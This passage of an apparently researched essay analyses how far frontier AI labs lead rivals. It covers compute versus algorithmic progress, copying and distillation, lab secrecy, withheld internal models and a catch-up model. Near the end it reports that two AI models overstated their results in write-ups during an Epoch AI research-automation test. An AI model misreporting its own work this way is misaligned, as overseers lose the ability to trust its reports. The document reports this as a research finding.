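Shared progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. Suppose a first-period model scored 50%. A model trained with the same compute and the later methods would have log-odds of 0.69, or a score of 1 / (1 + e^−0.69) ≈ 67%. The old methods with ten times the compute would have given 69%.

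The best models improved by far more than that. Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, which scored 30%, with GPT-4.5, the top model of the last, which scored 85%:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute (about 5,000 times as much) | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Residual | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

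Compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain. The researchers conclude that it explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

Techniques mattered much more for models trained with little compute. Google's Flan UL2 scored 17% after about 10^23.1 FLOP of training. NVIDIA's Minitron 4B later scored 18% with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and NVIDIA's own methods contributed about equally to that reduction. So a copied technique may do little to help a rival take the lead, but it can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an older capability.

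Mertens and colleagues also found that, within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after allowing for release period. Some of this gap must reflect models built for different purposes, and some is probably error in the compute figures. But if even part of it is real, labs can't reliably repeat their own best work, and someone who leaves with general knowledge of a lab's methods may not be able to either.

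### How far to trust the 80–90%

The figure describes how record-holding models changed over about two years, in which compute grew 5,000-fold, rather than the gap between two labs at one moment. If two labs have similar amounts of compute, as some of the leaders do, technique could explain nearly all the difference between them. Across all 809 models, compute accounted for only 32% of the variation in scores, and the residual for 47%.

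The compute figures for closed models are also outside estimates, including the 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5. If that figure is ten times too high, compute contributed 2.1 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, and the residual shrinks from −1.3 to −0.5. The large negative residual could mean that GPT-4.5 was inefficient for its size or that the compute estimate is too high.

A bigger problem is that β seems to be lower for large models. The estimate for the larger half of the major developers' models is 0.47. With that value, a 5,000-fold increase in compute adds only 1.7 to the log-odds, about two-thirds of the gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Shared progress in this group is estimated to be worth about 50 times the compute, instead of 7.5 times. These estimates are rough because the group has only 61 models, but they suggest that technique matters considerably more at the frontier than the headline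 result implies.

The rankings of individual companies deserve even less weight. DeepSeek ranks last in efficiency among the ten major developers, at 2.3 times the level of a typical small developer, compared with about 60 times for Microsoft. Yet among large models alone, DeepSeek appears about seven times as efficient as Meta. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are so imprecise that they are consistent with no advantage over small developers.

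Small models can also look more efficient than they are when a larger model supplied their training data, because researchers' compute figures leave out the compute used to train the larger model. This is probably true of Microsoft's small Phi models, which learned partly from synthetic text.

Nearly all of these results come from one exam. A second test, of hard math problems, gave similar results, with shared progress equivalent to using 11 times as much compute. But the study excluded reasoning models, and when the researchers added the ten excluded models, frontier progress depended less on compute.

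The data also stop in March 2025, and the pace has changed since then. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that across 13 OpenAI base models, error at predicting text from OpenAI's codebase has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That trend covers only one company and doesn't by itself show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from technique.

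### Techniques that work better at scale

In the MIT equation, a technique is worth the same multiple of compute to everyone, but some techniques help more in bigger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design might be worth 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A small lab that copied such a technique would get much less from it than the lab that invented it.

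Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for this effect experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They measured a technique's value as C / C′, where C and C′ are the compute that the old and new methods need to reach the same error. They first replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

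The gains also overlapped. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs (the main design for language models before the transformer), were equivalent to 7.9 times the compute, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. A rival that obtained a list of another lab's improvements would probably gain less than the separate gains would imply, especially if its model already had similar improvements.

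The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights. At a fairly high error, the transformer was worth 7.9 times the compute, and at a lower error, which takes more compute to reach, it was worth 29 times. They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute levels:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute levels |
|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer | 352× |
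| Following the Chinchilla rule instead of OpenAI's 2020 advice | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total was only about 20. Over that range, the gain slightly more than doubled, on average, with each tenfold increase in compute. If new techniques scale the same way, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would gain a little less than half as much from copying them.

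That condition may well not hold. The experiments with LSTMs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Epoch AI objects that the researchers had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. The transformer may also be a poor guide to what labs discover next, since the other architectural changes tested showed almost no dependence on scale.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested individual techniques on models with about 50 million and 110 million weights. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and checked how soon it reached the error of an unmodified model:

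| Technique | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model writes) | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to encode word order) | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization (keeps signals in the network at a steady size) | 1.84× | 1.42× |

The first two techniques were harmful in the smaller model and nearly neutral in the larger one, as the researchers expected of techniques that depend on scale. They classed the other two as equally useful at any scale, but both gave smaller gains in the larger model. The experiment used only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards, so it can't show whether any of these trends continue in larger models.

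Estimates for the same technique can also differ a lot. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts gives a gain equivalent to 7 to 11 times as much compute, while Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of 2. The upper figure of 11 comes from comparing the chip time used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways.

Scale also affects how hard a technique is to discover. If an idea looks useless in small experiments, a lab with few chips may drop it, and even a rich lab may hesitate to try it in a run that costs tens of millions of dollars. A rival that hears the idea worked in a full-size model doesn't have to decide whether to take that risk. A very short leak probably saves a rival the most in such cases. The report that OpenAI had used mixture-of-experts in GPT-4 was one such leak.

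Discovering a technique can take little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3 and added up the compute used in the papers that introduced them. Researchers could have developed about half of the techniques with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The transformer paper's experiments ran on a machine with eight chips and used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/7,500 of the compute used to train GPT-3.

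Barnett counted only published experiments, so the totals leave out failed attempts, secret techniques at closed labs, and most of the later work of checking that a technique still works in large models. Among techniques that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year.

### Can a lab with a tenth of the compute keep up?

In April 2026 Epoch AI considered whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute could stay competitive by inventing techniques, copying them or distilling the leaders' models. A method narrows the gap only if it helps these labs more than it helps the leaders. If both double their efficiency, the leaders still have ten times as much compute.

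Poorer labs could plausibly be better at inventing, because scarcity pushes them toward risky ideas that save compute, while a leader has more to lose by trying an unproven idea in a much larger run. DeepSeek, for example, invented GRPO and a form of attention that uses less memory. But richer labs can run more experiments, pay researchers more and benefit more from techniques that improve with scale. Epoch AI doubts that poorer labs will invent faster, pointing out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models even though neither was short of chips.

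The historical argument is weakened, as Epoch AI partly concedes, by the possibility that a rich lab didn't need its wealth to make a particular discovery. Barnett's figure for the transformer is consistent with this objection. Google may have developed the transformer first because it employed the right people.

Copying looks more promising, since it could spare a lab most of its experiments. The company accounts that Denain and Wu used for their estimates of research spending give an idea of the sums involved. The last two rows here follow from their percentages:

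| | OpenAI, 2024 | Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development computing | $5 billion | $216 million | $141 million |
| Final training runs | about $480 million | about $27 million | about $32 million |
| Experiments and everything else | about $4.5 billion | about $189 million | about $109 million |

The two Chinese companies still had to run experiments, but they spent only 2–4% as much on them as OpenAI did. Their models were worse than OpenAI's, so copying doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, a company evidently doesn't need an experiment budget as large as OpenAI's to stay fairly close to the frontier.

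A lab that copies a technique may also have to train a new model, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. This delay matters less than the shortage of compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a three-month training run puts the lab behind by a factor of 3^(1/4), or about 1.3, whereas it already has only a tenth of the leader's compute.

Labs can copy some techniques without training a new base model. Epoch AI's Anson Ho heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had re-created reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. The claim is plausible, since DeepSeek later needed only about two weeks of chip time for the reasoning stages of R1. If it is true, copying took much less time than the five months between o1's announcement and Anthropic's release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

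Rich labs also learn techniques from their rivals, since they and DeepSeek can read each other's papers. Open-weight developers share the most, so they may help the leading labs nearly as much as those labs help them. Epoch AI cites a study in which a firm's market value rose 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. A benefit of that size is far too small to replace ten times the compute.

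Epoch AI concludes that copying techniques and inventing new ones probably can't close a tenfold compute gap, and that distillation would only narrow it. A rough calculation shows that this is consistent with open-weight models trailing the frontier by only four to ten months.

Suppose a follower gets every technique as soon as the leader does. Efficiency improves threefold a year, and both labs increase their training compute 4.1-fold a year, the past rate for notable models that Gundlach and colleagues cite. The two together amount to a 12.3-fold improvement each year. A follower with a tenth of the compute then reaches the leader's current level after

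log(10) / log(12.3) ≈ 0.92 years, or 11 months.

If distillation makes the follower's compute four times as effective, the compute gap shrinks to a factor of 2.5 and the lag falls to about four months. A lab with far less compute than the leader can therefore stay a few months behind without ever catching up.

The lag depends heavily on the follower's compute continuing to grow. If it stopped growing, better techniques alone would take about 25 months to close a tenfold gap. Keeping pace is getting expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Chinese labs might rent or smuggle more chips, or eventually buy enough made in China, but Epoch AI doubts that the gap with American labs will narrow much in the next two or three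 years.

### What a copier needs

How quickly a rival can use a leaked technique depends on what else it needs. Most advances require a mixture of things, but one of them is usually the main obstacle:

| Main need | Example | What it takes to copy |
|---|---|---|
| An idea | The Chinchilla rule | One sentence, applied to the next training run |
| Data or training environments | AlphaFold 3 | Millions of predicted protein structures, which cost OpenFold about $15 million to generate |
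| Engineering | ZeRO, a way of dividing the memory needed for training among many chips | Skilled programmers and a large cluster to test on, but hardly any training |
| Large compute | GPT-4 | About 25,000 chips for three months, according to the leaked details |

Rival labs can copy only advances like the Chinchilla rule from a rumor or a published hint alone. Hiring someone who has built a similar system helps a lab copy ZeRO. Barnett estimates that testing ZeRO took hardware equivalent to about 50 NVIDIA H100 chips, though the experiments used negligible compute.

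Data may have become the most important of these needs, though it gets less attention than architecture. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured progress in algorithms came from better data. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including training environments, which are sets of automatically graded tasks that a model can practice on. A rival can try to build its own environments, buy from the same suppliers or use the leader's model to generate examples.

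An advance can also move from one row to another. Reasoning training started near the top of the table because a lab with a strong base model mainly needed to know that rewarding correct answers worked. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the benefit was equivalent to about ten times the pretraining compute. OpenAI then increased training compute tenfold for o3, and a rival needed a lot of compute as well as the idea to match that model.

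The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls over time. The fiftyfold saving in compute between Flan UL2 and Minitron 4B came within about two years, so a lab that lacks the compute to match a frontier model today may soon have enough, though the frontier will have moved by then.

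## Whether labs can now keep a lead private for longer

A rival with enough compute can train a similar model once it knows what to build. A lab can lengthen its private lead by stopping rivals from learning what to build, or by improving faster than they can follow. In 2026 the leading labs kept a good deal secret, but they also published some data about their progress that they would normally have withheld.

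### What inside information is worth

Buck Shlegeris tried to estimate the advantage of working at an AI company. Shlegeris's median guess is that a job at OpenAI or Anthropic is as useful as a crystal ball that reveals everything a well-connected outside researcher will know 2.5 months from now. The lab employees Shlegeris has asked gave a similar median estimate.

The figure is low mainly because Buck thinks the labs have little private information that matters for safety. Competition has also shortened the head start employees get on new models. Labs now tend to release a model soon after they finish training and testing it, and Buck doubts that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. Even when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it published test results within about six weeks of its staff starting to use the model.

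Employees also know less than outsiders might think. They can't see their competitors' secrets, and labs divide up some projects so that not every employee knows everything about their own lab's work. DeepSeek's V3 surprised most people, including staff at American labs. Gossip also narrows the gap between what employees and outsiders know, and Buck hears many of the rumors that labs collect about each other. He knows of relatively little that was common knowledge across the leading labs but hidden from the public.

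The estimate measures how much the information would help someone trying to make AI safe. Buck thinks the most useful inside knowledge is how labs train models to behave well, and that secret algorithms and architectures have mattered least. A competing lab might reverse that ranking and gain far more than 2.5 months from a single training recipe. The estimate is also relative to what Buck already hears, so an outsider without friends at the labs would be further behind.

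Buck expects this advantage to shrink in the near term and then perhaps grow. If one lab's AI systems speed up its research enough to put it clearly ahead, that lab will be under less pressure to release anything, and gossip may stop. Having information two months early would also matter more if progress were faster.

### OpenAI publishes its training record

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how well its base models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He wanted labs to adopt common limits based on such measurements and not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own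 curve and wrote that labs rarely share this kind of data (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of the −log p penalty that models are trained to reduce. Cotra and Denain found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, a sevenfold speedup. If the logarithms are natural, the probability a model typically gives to the correct next token rose about 2% a year before the change and has risen about 17% a year since.

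Rivals could learn from this record where OpenAI's recent gains had come from, but not the methods behind them. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same score, though they were almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period must have come mostly from post-training. Its base models then began to improve quickly, starting with GPT-5.3. A rival that had given up on better pretraining would have good reason to try again. Working out how far behind it was would be harder, because OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, and differences in how models split text into tokens also affect the score.

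The change may not have been much of a secret. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that public information explains most of it. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed an old problem and then caught up on scaling. If so, the speedup could be temporary, and competitors that hadn't had the problem would have less to copy.

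### What labs still hold back

Anthropic gave outsiders more access than OpenAI did but let them publish less of what they saw. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. The data covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, the compute used for each and the test scores of internal models.

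METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

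Anthropic evidently thinks it knows things that would help its rivals, but it could be wrong. OpenAI reportedly misjudged what others knew about reasoning models. At least one kind of data may not have stayed secret for long. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz suspected that the full version of METR's report contained Anthropic's pretraining loss. If so, Anthropic published some of the same data itself a month later.

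Labs have also become less open about their methods since 2020. OpenAI published most of GPT-3's method, withheld GPT-4's and hid o1's raw chain of thought. Lawsuits do little to stop departing staff from using what they remember, so labs have a strong reason to limit what each employee learns. Secrecy would be easier if AI agents did most of the engineering, because a small team could run a large project and fewer people could gossip or leave for a competitor.

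Labs can also discipline employees for sharing information. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job.

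METR is an evaluator, not a competitor, so the episode is weak evidence about leaks to rivals. But whichever account is right, OpenAI's employees now have more reason to be careful about what they say to outsiders. The three said in a letter they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

### Stronger models that stay inside

A lab that keeps its best model in-house prevents rivals from distilling it or studying how it behaves. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased "Model 2". According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz didn't know why Anthropic hadn't released it, but guessed that it might be specialized for internal work, too dangerous to release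 or likely to speed up competitors.

Axios reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far stronger than the ones they sold, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Many employees reportedly doubted that the strongest models could be released safely. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. These reasons have little to do with secrecy, but delaying or withholding models would affect rivals in much the same way.

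The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that releasing a model shrinks the leader's lead, because rivals can distill it or use it to automate their own research. It still favors early release in most cases, partly because a large gap between internal and public models concentrates power. It suggests labs should release a model capable of automating most AI research before using it for that purpose internally, which would leave almost no private lead in the most important capability.

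Withholding models also makes it harder for labs to trust each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while facing a shared risk of disaster. If each firm can see the other's progress, it can respond soon after the other speeds up. If a new capability stays hidden for a fixed period before release, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to break an informal agreement to go slowly.

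### A model of catching up

The economist Li Gan wrote down a simple model of how a follower catches up with a leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies it to two countries, but it works equally well for two labs. The follower makes some progress through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the gap each month by learning from the leader:

follower's monthly progress = a + δG

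Here a is what the follower achieves alone, G is the capability gap and δ is the share of the gap that closes each month. If the leader advances by v a month, the gap stops changing when the two are moving at the same speed, v = a + δG. The gap therefore settles at

G = (v − a) / δ

Suppose the leader gains 1 unit of capability a month, while the follower gains 0.5 units on its own and closes another 10% of the gap by learning from the leader. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real lab. The gap settles at (1 − 0.5)/0.1 = 5 units, because the follower then learns 0.5 units a month from the leader and both labs gain 1 unit a month. The leader takes five months to gain 5 units, so its lead is five months.

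| Illustrative case | Leader's pace | Follower's own pace | Share of gap closed monthly | Gap | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 5 units | 5 months |
| Leader doubles its pace | 2 | 0.5 | 10% | 15 units | 7.5 months |
| Both double their own pace | 2 | 1 | 10% | 10 units | 5 months |
| Leader halves what the follower learns | 1 | 0.5 | 5% | 10 units | 10 months |

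In this model, secrecy lengthens the lead more than speed does. Doubling the leader's pace lengthens the lead by only 50%, and however fast the leader moves, the lead can't settle above 10 months (1/δ). Halving what leaks out doubles the lead.

The lead also takes time to change. Four months after the leader doubles its pace, the gap in ability has grown from 5 units to 8.3, but the lead has fallen to 4.3 months because the leader now advances further each month. The lead doesn't return to five months until nearly seven months after the change. Anyone who tracked only the lead in months could conclude that the follower was catching up while the gap in ability was widening.

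If the leader stops altogether, the follower needs longer than the original lead to catch up, because it has less left to learn as it gets closer. In the starting case, the follower takes 6.9 months to close the five-month lead.

The full version of Gan's model lets both sides speed up as their compute grows and as AI helps with research. If a follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, 10.6% of the gap closes each month and the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. But Gan took both durations from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the 81% depends heavily on them. In the simpler constant-speed version, a four-month lead would imply 94% and an eight-month lead 58%. So the model isn't evidence that followers get four-fifths of their progress from leaders, even though the six-month lag is close to what researchers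 have measured for open-weight models.

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so secrecy should protect a lab much less against its closest rivals than against a company with a tenth of its chips.

The model's biggest simplification is the fixed share, which means a follower learns steadily from the leader's best work, whether or not the leader has released it. Real labs learn much of it in bursts, when a rival publishes or puts a model on sale. If labs withhold more, the share should fall and leads should lengthen, but nobody has measured by how much.

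### Is one lab pulling ahead?

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI assistance with research probably explained most of the increase. The acceleration is easier to see when unreleased models are included. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

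OpenAI's training record also shows faster progress, so this may be closer to the third row of the table, with both labs moving faster and the lead in months about the same. It would resemble the second row if Anthropic alone had sped up.

Another, less flattering explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that it was catching up with OpenAI. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time of its first reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Discussing METR's findings, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* asks whether this was the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, reaching Anthropic about a year later. If so, OpenAI's advantage lasted much longer than the five months between o1-preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A rival can evidently learn a technique quickly and still take a long time to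 get the full benefit from it. But Anthropic was concentrating on coding agents in this period, and general tests may undervalue that work.

### Whether AI agents will speed up rediscovery

Once rivals know a result is possible, agents can already help them rediscover it, as researchers using public models did with the hyperclique hypothesis. Inventing a training method is harder, because a computer can check a proof but a lab usually has to pay for training runs to find out whether a new method works.

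In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

These results suggest that a lab couldn't yet rely on agents alone to uncover a rival's secret technique. However, the test covered only one method, and a real lab would have experienced researchers directing the agents and perhaps a rumor about where to look. Two newer models did better, though they didn't fully solve the task. They already had information about the method, so their results are better evidence about copying than about rediscovery.

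A small team can still find large improvements without the leaders' resources. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. The run cost around $500,000 and used roughly half as much compute as GPT-3. Magic compared itself only with open-weight models, so it may have rediscovered what the closed labs already knew. That would weaken the position of a lab relying on secret pretraining methods, since a company with far fewer chips would have found something similar.

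Future leads may depend heavily on who has the best research agents. When a lab sells its strongest model, competitors can use it to speed up their own research. Anthropic has begun trying to prevent this with safeguards that block its models from doing frontier AI research for customers, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. If the safeguards work, competitors will have to rely on their own agents or on open-weight ones.
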